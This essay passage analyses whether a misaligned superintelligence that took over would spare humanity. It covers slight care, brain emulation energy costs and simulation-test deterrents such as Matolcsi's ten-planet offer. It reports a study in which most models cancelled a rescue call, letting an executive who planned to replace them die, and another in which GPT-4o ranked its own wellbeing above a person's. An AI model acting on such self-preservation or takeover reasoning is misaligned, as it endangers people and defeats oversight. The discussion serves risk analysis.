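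If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%, almost the same as his original figure. But he agreed that they are correlated, because evidence that humans wouldn't pay to save strangers would also be evidence against AIs caring about humans. The combined chance should therefore be lower than 84%. In the same comment he raised the chance that rapid expansion kills most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. The 25% seems to refer to expansion alone, for which his earlier guess was 15%.

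His optimism depends heavily on the outside payments. Without them, slight care would protect people about 30% of the time instead of about 70%, given the 35% chance that AIs themselves care and the same 15% chance that this isn't enough. Christiano was more hopeful about slight care. He could see someone putting its probability as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

### When a billionth is too much to pay

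Greenblatt gives three reasons why an AI might care slightly and still let people die.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued the future 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it wanted by about 0.4%. That is nearly 300 million times the share of the universe it would lose by waiting. Even a discount of 0.0012% a year would mean a loss of a millionth per month, which would still be enough to cause trouble. But Greenblatt argues that impatient AIs have less reason to take over, since a takeover takes time, and more reason to accept a deal that people offer them now.

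Several AIs might also be racing one another. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival's industry is then twice as large, so the AI that paused has a third of their combined industry instead of half. If those shares become permanent, it loses a sixth of everything, about ten billion times as much as an AI with no rival would lose from a month's delay. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

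A long race could also select against AIs that care about people. One commenter argued that tiny amounts of care would be particularly likely to disappear over many generations of AIs building other AIs. Greenblatt replied that an AI could put its own power first and act on its other wishes once its position was secure. That would preserve the wish, but it would help only the people who were still alive by then.

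Finally, the AI might never act on its wish to keep humans alive. People and organizations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that have little to do with their other work, even when doing so would take little effort. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely for an AI that is managing an industrial expansion anyway, and it does seem surprising for a superintelligence to let humanity die through poor administration.

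### Fixed shares and best uses

A reader of Greenblatt's notes found a deeper problem. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spend 1% of their grocery money on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to the same universe without them, but still prefer gaining an extra galaxy to keeping the people.

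Two imaginary AIs make smiley faces and also want people to survive. Each can save everyone by waiting a month.

The first AI divides its resources into fixed shares and gives a billionth to human survival. With 10^21 stars within reach, that share is a trillion stars. The delay would lose the AI 15 billion stars, which is well within that share. A three-year delay might be enough to save the Earth as well, and the 550 billion stars lost would still be within the share.

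The second AI puts every star to its single best use. It values human survival as much as a million stars' worth of smiley faces, but it doesn't wait a month, because waiting would lose it 15 billion stars' worth.

Now suppose that only 10^12 stars are within reach. A month's delay still costs the same share, but that share is now 15 stars.

| | 10^12 stars within reach | 10^21 stars within reach |
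|---|---|---|
| Cost of a month's delay | 15 stars | 15 billion stars |
| AI that gives people a billionth of its wealth | Has 1,000 stars to spend, so it waits | Has a trillion stars to spend, so it waits |
| AI that values people as much as a million stars | Waits | Doesn't wait |

The second AI cares about people the same amount in both columns. It lets them die in the larger universe because it has more to gain there. Telling it that human survival would take only a tiny fraction of its wealth would make no difference, because it compares what it gets from each use of a star, regardless of how small a share of its wealth the star is.

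The difference comes from the shape of the AI's utility function. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the amounts of wealth an agent spends on its various aims. If its utility is

*U* = *w*₁ ln *x*₁ + *w*₂ ln *x*₂ + ...,

and the weights add up to 1, the agent does best by spending exactly the share *w*₁ on the first aim, *w*₂ on the second, and so on, however rich it becomes. The logarithm means that each doubling of the wealth spent on an aim adds the same amount of utility, so the ten-billionth star adds much less than the tenth. If its utility is instead

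*U* = *v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + ...,

an extra star is always worth the same, and the agent does best by spending everything on the aim with the highest *v*. This is the case of the peaches and apples.

Greenblatt accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep people alive out of slight care, since they merely happened to be using the matter first. By slight care he means a willingness to give up a billionth of its resources, even after the AI learns how much it has. He thinks this kind of care is fairly natural. Even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone meant giving up so little.

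His critics reply that this describes humans and committees better than it describes AIs trained to maximize rewards. One reader estimated that the matter needed to keep a person comfortable could, if turned into an extremely efficient computer, perform about 10^39 operations every second, as many as all existing computers would perform in roughly three billion years. The AI that puts everything to its best use would therefore build the computer instead of supporting the person, but the estimate makes no difference to the AI that gives each aim a fixed share of its resources, because it has an equally enormous amount of computing for its other aims.

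An agent can calculate that a galaxy contains billions of stars and still get little extra satisfaction from having another one. So a superintelligence this insensitive to scale wouldn't necessarily lose many of its general abilities, although another critic thought it would. A better reason for pessimism is again that the AIs that take over are likely to be ones that always want more, like the second AI in the table.

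An AI might also leave people alone without weighing their value against that of the resources they use. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that training on human culture could produce a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming those who already existed. This could protect people even if the AI put every spare star to its best use, because it wouldn't count their planet as spare. Respecting boundaries is also closer to how people ordinarily think about killing, since most people don't weigh their neighbours' lives against what they could gain by killing them.

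### Other small wishes

An AI that acts on wishes worth only a billionth of its resources may have many of them. Most wouldn't threaten people. If the AI gave each wish a fixed share, it could devote one billionth to people, another to gold obelisks and another to whales, and satisfy all three. The number of wishes alone would become a problem only if there were about a billion of them, because together they would use up everything the AI owned.

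An AI's other wishes are dangerous when they also concern humans or the Earth. It might want to restore the Earth's ecosystems, fill the planet with more intelligent life, or make it as beautiful as possible, and each of these could be easier without humans. In the discussion under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of its desires devoted to protecting the weak couldn't have another trillionth for exercising power over others or watching its enemies suffer. The reader thought death might be preferable to whatever such an AI decided to do with humanity.

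Christiano conceded that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflicted with what they wanted. He was arguing only against the idea that it would have no preference either way and would kill them for their atoms. That is a fair defence of his argument, but it also limits what the argument can show. If tiny preferences decide the outcome, harmful ones matter as much as kind ones, and we can't tell which to expect from how few resources it would take to keep humans alive.

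Human treatment of animals illustrates the problem. People spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, and much more than that on raising them for meat, milk and eggs. People who care about animals also don't always want the species to continue. One reader of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* hated factory farming and would have given up a large part of their wealth to end it, but wouldn't have minded a future with no chickens.

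### Helping people by changing them

Soares's doubts were mostly about what it means to help someone. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. The fish would then get something he valued more than what they had wanted. An AI that cared slightly about humans might change them too, as Hibbard's design would have.

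Respecting people's wishes wouldn't necessarily solve this. Soares imagined an AI that used a trillionth of its resources to grant people whatever they asked for, with the result that only the most careful people avoided harm. He compared this to letting teenagers commit themselves permanently to their current philosophies. The problem is even clearer with a baby, because an AI that satisfied only the baby's present preferences might never let the baby grow up.

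Christiano thought this made kindness sound much more delicate than it is. When people try to help a creature and it clearly hates what they are doing, they usually try something else. If a weaker species told humans it didn't want to die, most humans wouldn't need a theory of its ideal preferences to know that they shouldn't kill it. Another participant added that anyone worried about misunderstanding aliens could simply leave them alone.

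Oliver Habryka, who helps run the website that hosted the discussion, expected the concept of kindness itself to change as an AI became more intelligent. He compared this with how people stopped caring what the gods wanted because they came to think that the concept of gods didn't describe anything real, not because they had become crueller. An AI might similarly decide that "what existing humans want" was a confused idea, and care about a different sort of being instead. One weakness of the comparison is that living humans could tell the AI it was making a mistake, whereas gods don't object when people stop believing in them.

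The exchange made Soares a little more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep the existing people and warp them into something it preferred, instead of killing them. This concession about extinction is hardly comforting, and Greenblatt's definition of death would count some of the warped people as dead.

### Evidence from humans and current models

Christiano expects an AI to care slightly about humans mainly because humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, care slightly about weaker creatures. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on such creatures, so an AI that spent less than a trillionth would have to be at least a million times less kind. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to many accidents of history. For example, people evolved to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, and understood others by imagining themselves in their place.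 He sees no reason for an AI to repeat this history.

Christiano draws the opposite lesson from the list. If ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, kindness has many possible sources, and other minds are likely to have some of them. Training might add another, since AI companies train models on human writing and reward them for at least appearing kind. He was more persuaded by the counterargument that evolution shaped human motives mostly before people were clever enough to see when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. But continued training should remove kindness only if kindness is a disadvantage in training.

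In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to measure what language models prefer. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, each described in a sentence or two, then calculated the utilities that best explained the choices. To compare the value models placed on human lives, they varied how many people each outcome saved and where those people lived. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave lives in different countries very unequal weights, with one Japanese life worth roughly ten American lives. They also ranked GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

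These weights are unfair but far above a billionth. The researchers also modelled the value of saving *N* people as rising with the logarithm of *N*. An agent with diminishing returns of this kind divides its wealth into fixed shares. The curve would support Greenblatt if it described a superintelligence's goals, but the researchers chose it to fit answers about ordinary quantities, so it can't show how a model would value the ten-billionth star. The models also had to choose one outcome in each pair, so a faint or arbitrary leaning could look like a settled preference.

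Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, tested models in situations where they appeared to be acting rather than answering questions. In one deliberately contrived scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models were willing to cancel it, knowing that the executive would die.

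This is bad news for anyone who hopes that models will put human life first, but a model could care slightly about people without going that far. To save the person, the model had to give up its own continued operation, a far greater sacrifice than a billionth of its resources. Someone who would let a stranger drown to save themselves might still throw a rope if they could do so without risk. The models in both studies are also well out of date, and a model may treat an artificial scenario as a story.

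Soares doesn't think kind behaviour from language models is much evidence that they care about people. A model can learn to predict how a caring person would sound without caring about anyone. Even if it did care about something, he would expect it to care about things that usually go along with human welfare, and a superintelligence could find ways to have those without humans, as in the smile-maker example. Christiano sees no reason to apply this suspicion to AIs and not to humans, whose kindness also came from a process that was selecting for something else.

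The reader who raised the peaches and apples had another doubt about judging models by quick choices. A superintelligence would have to keep choosing to spare the Earth throughout a long plan. If it had a 99% chance of sparing people at each of a thousand steps, and each choice was independent, it would spare them at every step only about once in 23,000 attempts. An AI that could decide once and stick to it wouldn't face these odds, but one can't tell from a model's answer to a single question whether it is that kind of AI.

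## Running every human mind on computers

An AI could use the entire Earth and still keep everyone on it in some form by scanning each person's brain and running the result as an emulation. Emulated people would need no farmland or breathable air, so the AI wouldn't have to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for sunlight to reach Earth or limit its industry's heat to protect crops. They would need only a tiny fraction of its computing power, so the AI could take all the resources at issue in the resource-use argument and lose almost nothing by keeping people.

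The roboticist Hans Moravec was making a version of this reply by the 1990s. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, predicted that organizations of robots would spread through space and, as they ran out of undeveloped territory, compete by finding ever more refined uses for the matter they already held. He thought people adapted to life on Earth were ill-equipped to join them. But the blog post *Are We Living in a Simulation?* quotes him as saying that AIs with enough computing power could work out the past movements of atoms and use them to re-create human society: "It will cost them very little to preserve us this way."

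Nobody knows how to trace atoms backward like that, and in recent versions of the reply the AI scans people while they are still available. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, compared with less than a billionth for keeping the Earth intact. Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, expects AIs to leave humanity a tiny share of the universe. In the discussion that followed, he suggested that the option using the fewest resources might be to digitize everyone, then run them or rebuild their bodies when it was more convenient. The AI could then start its industrial expansion on Earth immediately instead of losing a galaxy for every few years of delay. He added that an AI willing to spare even less could skip the scans and restart humanity later from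 genetic data and internet archives, though this would kill everyone now alive.

### From a brain to a running program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only has to imitate the brain's outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

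The first step is to scan the brain, which present methods destroy in the process. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The images contain little information about the chemistry that determines how strongly each neuron responds, so researchers also want recordings of brain activity made while the animal was alive.

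The next step is to model what each part does. Sandberg and Bostrom think this could work without anyone understanding how a brain produces thought, as long as the modellers have a complete list of parts and the rules for how each one changes from moment to moment. Those rules have to cover learning, because if the synapses (the connections between neurons) never changed, the emulated person would probably be severely confused and unable to form lasting memories.

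A computer then applies the rules over and over, perhaps thousands of times for each second of experience. The emulation also needs a simulated world and a simulated body, which turns its nerve signals into movement and sends sensations back. The world doesn't need to be very detailed. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, points out that the program could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and fill in what people see through a microscope only when they look.

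### How much computing a mind needs

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human mind vary widely because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail matters. Bostrom's first estimate takes the computation needed to sharpen contrast as the retina does, which engineers have already replicated, and scales it up to the whole brain, giving about 10^14 operations a second. His second multiplies the number of synapses by how often they carry signals, giving 10^16 to 10^17. He expects good hardware to need fewer operations than the brain's structure suggests, since brains probably use a lot of duplication to make up for unreliable neurons.

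Sandberg and Bostrom work through the options by level of detail. A coarse model has 10^13 connections between groups of neurons. At one operation per connection and 100 updates a second, it takes 10^15 operations a second. A much finer model divides every neuron into short compartments and tracks the electrical state of each. With 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations for each update and 10,000 updates a second, the total is

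10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22.

Simulating a brain's individual molecules would take about 10^43 operations per second. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25, though they were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. He thinks 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

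Carlsmith's figure is towards the low end of these estimates, which helps the reply, but he estimates only the computing needed to do whatever a brain can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper. He explicitly leaves out consciousness and the identity of any particular person, so a program could meet his standard without having anybody's memories. An emulation has to preserve what makes one brain different from another, which might require much more detail.

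### The energy for 8.2 billion emulations

Suppose that 10^15 is enough anyway. Running everyone alive would take

8.2 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 8.2 × 10^24 operations a second.

The best AI chips today perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so running every human mind would take about 8 × 10^12 watts, or 8 terawatts. That is one kilowatt per person, ten times what a living body uses. It is only 2 × 10^−14 of the Sun's output, and about a twenty-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

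One high-end chip per person could do this much arithmetic, but it wouldn't have enough memory. Even Sandberg and Bostrom's coarse model needs 50 terabytes, about as much as 200 such chips have in total. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that memory and the links between processors are now the main hardware limits on modelling mammal brains. The AI would need machines with more memory relative to their processing power, and today's versions would draw considerably more than a kilowatt per person.

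Simulating bodies and surroundings would add to the computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, which they call a minuscule fraction of the total. That holds for a detailed brain model, but if a brain can run on 10^15 operations a second, a private world for each person would increase the computation by roughly half.

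More detailed brains would make a much greater difference to the total.

| What the emulation reproduces | Operations a second per person | Power for everyone on today's chips | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 8 terawatts | 2 × 10^−14 |
| Individual neurons firing | 10^18 | 8,000 terawatts | 2 × 10^−11 |
| Electrical state along every branch | 10^22 | 80 million terawatts | 2 × 10^−7 |
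| Chemistry inside the cells | 10^25 | 80 billion terawatts | 2 × 10^−4 |

(The second row may be too low. Carlsmith noticed that it doesn't fit Sandberg and Bostrom's own method, since 10^15 connections, ten operations for each and 1,000 updates a second come to 10^19.)

On today's chips, emulating a person takes little energy only if fairly simple models are good enough. An emulation that needed more than 2 × 10^19 operations a second would use more power than one person's share of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so the AI would give up less energy by leaving a gap in its Dyson sphere to let that sunlight through.

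A superintelligence would presumably have better chips. If they were a thousand times more efficient, the coarse model would run on one watt per person, or 8 gigawatts for everyone, about the output of eight large nuclear reactors. Known physics allows such chips. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. The improved chips would use 10^−15 joules for each operation, enough to erase about 350,000 bits at that minimum. With the same chips, running everyone on even the model that tracks every branch of every neuron would take 2 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output, about half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

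The computers would take up little space. Bostrom mentions a design by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10^21 instructions a second. At 10^15 instructions a second per person, one cube could run a million people, and the cubes for all of humanity would fit in a bucket. Bostrom also cites a rough estimate of 10^42 operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. He calculates that it could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

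The AI could also run people slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, everyone would need only 8 gigawatts on today's chips, and if their world slowed down with them, they wouldn't notice. But a year of experience would take a thousand years and use the same energy as at normal speed, about 3 × 10^10 joules per person. Running people slowly helps an AI that is short of power now, but it saves no energy in the long run unless slower hardware also uses less energy per operation.

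### What living people need besides food

Comparing an emulation's kilowatt with a body's 100 watts makes emulation look worse than it is, because it leaves out the sunlight needed to grow the body's food. Farms and pastures cover about 4.8 × 10^13 square metres. If the AI covered that land with solar panels that were 20% efficient, it would get about 1,800 terawatts of electricity, or 220 kilowatts per person. Industry, transport and heating use only another 2.4 kilowatts per person.

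| How the AI keeps one person | Power it uses or gives up |
|---|---|
| Emulation at 10^15 operations a second, on today's chips | 1 kilowatt |
| Living body, with food grown under lamps and today's industry | About 7 kilowatts |
| Living body, with today's farmland and industry | About 220 kilowatts |
| Living body, on an Earth that keeps all its sunlight | More than 4 megawatts |

Emulating people would take about 200 times less energy than feeding them by present-day farming, and 4,000 times less than keeping Earth intact. The saving over feeding them with crops grown under lamps is much smaller. If a mind took 10^16 operations a second instead of 10^15, growing food under lamps would use less energy than emulation. Better chips would reverse that, since no technology will reduce a human body's energy needs to one watt.

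For an AI on its way to other galaxies, these amounts of power matter far less than delay. Each year it waits, it loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe, so it loses a trillionth in about two days. Greenblatt's figure of a trillionth therefore seems to require collecting and scanning all of humanity with no more than about two days' delay. He expects scanning people to cause a delay comparable to moving them into shelters. He guesses that keeping people in their bodies would take between the same amount of resources as uploading them and a thousand times as much, so he doesn't expect many forced uploads. An AI with any respect for people's wishes could spare the small amount of extra resources and leave them as they are.

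### Keeping scans without running them

An AI that would not give people even a kilowatt could store their scans without running them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain model that includes the electrical state of every branch of every neuron takes about 10^16 bytes, or 8.2 × 10^25 bytes for everyone. Today's largest hard drives hold about 30 terabytes and weigh around 700 grams, so enough of them to hold everyone would weigh some 2 billion tonnes, about as much as the steel the world makes in a year.

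A superintelligence could probably store human minds in far less material. If it needed a thousand carbon atoms per bit, as many as in one of the molecular smiley faces in the earlier example, it could store every human mind in 13 tonnes of carbon.

An AI in a hurry might not know which details mattered, so it could keep the raw microscope images, at about 10^21 bytes per person. That is 100,000 times as much data as a record of only the details that matter. Storing the images for everyone would take 1.3 million tonnes of carbon, which is still a trivial amount for an AI that can dismantle Mercury. Once made, the records would need protection from damage but hardly any power.

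### How far emulation has got

As of mid-2026, uploading a person remained almost entirely theoretical, and nobody had a complete working emulation of even a very simple animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the map, with simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours, but these models are still some way short of emulating a whole worm. In 2020 someone working on such a model told Carlsmith that nobody had captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

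The fruit fly is the largest animal whose whole adult brain researchers have finished mapping. A fly's brain has around 140,000 neurons, and a single graphics chip can simulate a nervous system of that size. Models built on the fly maps reproduce the activity of some circuits that biologists already understood. Researchers have also imaged several whole brains of young zebrafish and traced the neurons with software, but as of September 2025 they were still correcting errors in the tracing.

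Mammals are much harder. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly 1/500 of its brain. Images of a whole mouse brain could fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Research groups have also run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but these use greatly simplified neurons and don't model any particular person.

Current brain maps and models may be missing something essential. Most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, and most maps contain little information about which molecules sit at each synapse. No one has recorded nearly all the neurons of any animal at once with enough precision to catch every signal. Without such recordings, many different settings of a model can fit the same map, and researchers don't yet know how to work out what a neuron does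 from its shape and connections alone. In a copy of a person's mind, a wrong setting might change their temperament or lose a memory, and nobody would have a recording of the original brain to check the copy against.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it at about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the world's annual income would pay for about a dozen brains. Human neurons would probably cost more to map, because they are larger and more tangled than those of a baby fish.

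Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so we can't infer much from their slow progress about how fast a superintelligence could go. Much of the expense is human labour spent correcting software's mistakes, which a capable AI could probably take over early. The AI would still have to do harder things, such as finding out by experiment which details of the brain matter and building machines to handle billions of brains.

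### Scanning people before it is too late

The claim that an AI could easily spare the resources to keep every human mind is usually about an AI that already controls the Sun or the galaxy. But people would first have to survive the AI's early growth, which is what threatens to kill them. An AI that had just taken over would control an economy about the size of humanity's, with around 20 terawatts of power. Running every human mind on computers would take 40% of that power, more than twice the electricity the world now generates. That share would shrink as the AI's industry grew, but if that industry were on Earth, its growth would also heat the planet.

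| AI's energy use compared with humanity's today | Share needed to run everyone | Warming from industrial heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 40% | 0.01 °C |
| 100 times | 0.4% | 1 °C |
| 1,000 times | 0.04% | 10 °C |

These figures again assume 10^15 operations a second and today's chips. They imply a period when the AI would have enough energy to save everyone and everyone would still be alive. If its energy use doubled every year, this period would last a little over three years, as use grew from 100 to 1,000 times the present level. If it doubled every month, the period would last about 100 days. Scanning everyone in one month would require more than 270 million scanners, each handling one brain a day.

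A reader of Nesov's essay raised the problem that an AI might find it most efficient to turn the living world into computers before it had worked out how to upload anybody, and an even slightly impatient AI might not wait. Nesov agreed that the wish to preserve humanity has to form while there is still something left to preserve.

The AI's patience also affects how large a sacrifice this would be. A patient AI would compare the few terawatts needed to run everyone with everything it would ever own, so it wouldn't matter that the power was needed early. An AI that gave people a fixed trillionth of its current power couldn't run everyone until it had about 8 × 10^24 watts, or 2% of the Sun's output. By then, there would be nobody left to scan if the AI had done much of its early growth on Earth.

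The AI could avoid the rush by preserving the brains and scanning them later. Chemical preservation is already the first step in making a connectome, and researchers have preserved a whole pig's brain well enough to keep its synapses. All human brains together weigh about 11 million tonnes, slightly more than the steel the world produces in two days. The AI would need a great many machines to collect and preserve the brains, but it wouldn't yet need to know which details mattered or have computers to run anyone on. However, it would have to kill people to preserve their brains, and whether they had survived in any sense would depend on what it did afterwards.

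The AI could also move people into shelters until scanning was ready. This would keep them biologically alive, and once the shelters were working, the AI would have little to gain by scanning anyone. Supporting each person there might take several kilowatts, which would be a noticeable drain on a young AI's power supply but negligible for one with a Dyson sphere. The power saved by emulation would therefore matter most early on, when the AI would be least able to emulate people.

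### Able to, but with what reason?

These calculations show only what an AI could do. An indifferent AI would have no use for a technology that copies human minds, so it might never develop one, let alone build 270 million scanners. Even if it had everyone's scans, it would have a better use for the power needed to run them.

Emulated people would also compete directly with the AI for its computers. A farmer uses soil and rain, which the AI would have to convert into something else before it could use them, but an emulation uses hardware that could already run another copy of the AI. To justify using that hardware, the emulation would have to do more valuable work than the copy, which a human mind almost certainly couldn't.

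People who make this reply generally accept that it works only if a superintelligence has some motive to keep humans. According to the headline of a 1995 *Wired* profile, listed in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec wasn't worried about robots displacing people because "the Robots Will Love Us". Nesov hopes for a much weaker concern, like the one people would probably feel for a civilization of intelligent octopuses. They wouldn't want it to die out if saving it was safe and took almost no resources. He thinks training on human writing could give AIs that much concern, but he says his argument fails if they lack it, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 20%.

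Emulation lowers the amount of concern for people that an AI would need in order to keep every human mind. For an AI that gives each of its aims a fixed share of its resources, the share needed drops from around a billionth to around a trillionth, by Greenblatt's figures. This changes the outcome only for AIs whose concern for people falls between those two numbers. An AI that cared more could leave people their bodies and the Earth its sunlight, and one that didn't care at all wouldn't run a single person, even if that took only one watt.

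## Brain scans kept for trade, and an AI that may be in a test

An AI that gave people zero weight might still keep them if someone else offered it something in return. Redwood Research names two ways this could happen. The AI could trade with aliens it meets in this universe, or it could take part in acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on such trades. Premise 2 of the resource-use argument is that nobody else gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, so a reliable offer would defeat the argument even if the AI cared about no one.

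### Selling scans to aliens

Soares thinks an AI that killed everyone might first scan people's brains and store the scans, in case it later met aliens who would trade for them. An AI that wanted paperclips would trade them for paperclips, or for matter to make them from. The aliens might then run the scans and give the people a small part of their territory. Humans might make similar trades if they built a friendly AI, spread into space and came across an AI that had wiped out its makers. Soares imagines humans offering every such AI a star for the minds it had kept. An AI that could predict such offers would have a reason to keep minds.

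He doesn't count this as humanity trading with the AI, because by the time of the sale everyone is dead and the AI owns everything people might have used to trade. Whether the people in the scans live again depends on aliens being kind enough to pay for strangers and competent enough to give them lives they would want. The aliens' reasons for paying wouldn't affect the AI's decision, but they do affect how much hope the idea justifies, because nobody has any evidence about how kind aliens are.

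Aliens might also care how the AI had treated its makers. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, compares the AI to a stranded hitchhiker who promises to pay a driver once they reach town, where he could run off instead. People, like the driver, do their part first, by building the AI. If it then kills them, other AIs that find out may refuse to deal with it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this worry in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to their book. They expect advanced AIs to deal with one another for benefits they can verify, not out of honour, and they think people aren't clever enough to take part in such deals. An AI could then kill everyone on Earth and still be perfectly reliable with its equals. Their view seems more plausible than a universe of AIs that punish betrayal on principle, but it doesn't affect the sale of scans, because a buyer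 can inspect those before paying.

### From Nelson's promise to Matolcsi's ten planets

An AI might also spare people because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that whoever ran it would reward mercy. In a 2007 mailing list post, Rolf Nelson proposed using this suspicion as a deterrent. He imagined an AI that takes over in 2040 and is about to turn the Earth into computers to calculate something to 400 decimal places. Nelson promised publicly that if humanity got a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue one, with the same beliefs and observations, and run it up to the moment of decision. He would switch the copy off if it went ahead, but let it finish its calculation if it relented. The real rogue AI would have read the promise on the internet and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

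Bostrom called a similar idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes it as applying to an AI that has easily satisfied goals and thinks it may well be in a simulation. Such an AI might do whatever it expects its simulators to reward, because it needs little from the universe and so gives up little by obeying.

Turchin wrote his message for AIs to read. It offers about 40 arguments for keeping humans, and he regards it as a last line of defence for when everything else has failed. He removed Nelson's assumption that humanity itself must succeed, because a friendly AI anywhere in the universe could run the tests. He estimates at least a 50% chance that an AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test is mainly about violence towards its creators:

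0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005.

The AI would therefore face at least a 0.5% risk that someone would switch it off for killing people. Turchin thinks it could avoid this by using less than a millionth of its resources on them, so the risk would be 5,000 times larger than the share of resources given up. In an online discussion he gave a rougher figure of 2%, based on a 10% chance that the AI is in a simulation and a 10% chance that it meets aliens, with a one-in-ten chance in each case that having kept humans would matter.

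The 50% in the first calculation relies on Bostrom's simulation argument, which doesn't give a probability by itself. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* points out that the argument shows only that at least one of three possibilities holds: almost no civilisations reach the necessary technology, almost none of the civilisations that reach it choose to simulate people like their ancestors, or people like us are almost certainly in a simulation. Someone can accept the argument and still reject the last possibility.

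Turchin's message also includes an objection from a reader, Donald Hobson. Hobson argues that an AI that cares only about the real world will act as if its world is real, however much it doubts this, because nothing it does in a simulation matters to it. Turchin answers that developers might test an AI in a simulation and release a copy into the real world only if it behaved well. That would give the AI a reason to behave well in the simulation, but only in tests of that kind.

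In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) gives a better answer, which is to reward the AI outside the simulation. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and spreads across the universe. Some people then use a little of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build AI. In each simulation, an AI with other goals takes over. To pass the test, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people otherwise unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

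An AI that has really taken over can't tell that it isn't in one of these tests, so it has to consider both possibilities.

| | The AI is in a test | The AI is in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| It spares the Earth | Gains ten planets | Gives up one planet |
| It uses the Earth | Gets a server at best | Keeps everything |

Let *p* be the AI's credence that it is in such a test. If it values every planet equally and the server is worth nothing to it, sparing the Earth pays when

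10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11.

So a credence of a little over 9% is enough. With a reward of *r* planets, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). At Turchin's 0.5%, the reward would have to exceed 199 planets, which is still very little for a civilisation that owns galaxies.

However, the AI would lose more than a planet if sparing people delayed its expansion. A year's delay would put about 180 billion stars out of its reach. Matolcsi accepts this and proposes a larger reward. He calculates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, even if rival civilisations were expanding towards it, and he thinks people would readily set aside a ten-millionth of their wealth for rewards. If all of that went to one AI, the reward would again be ten times the loss.

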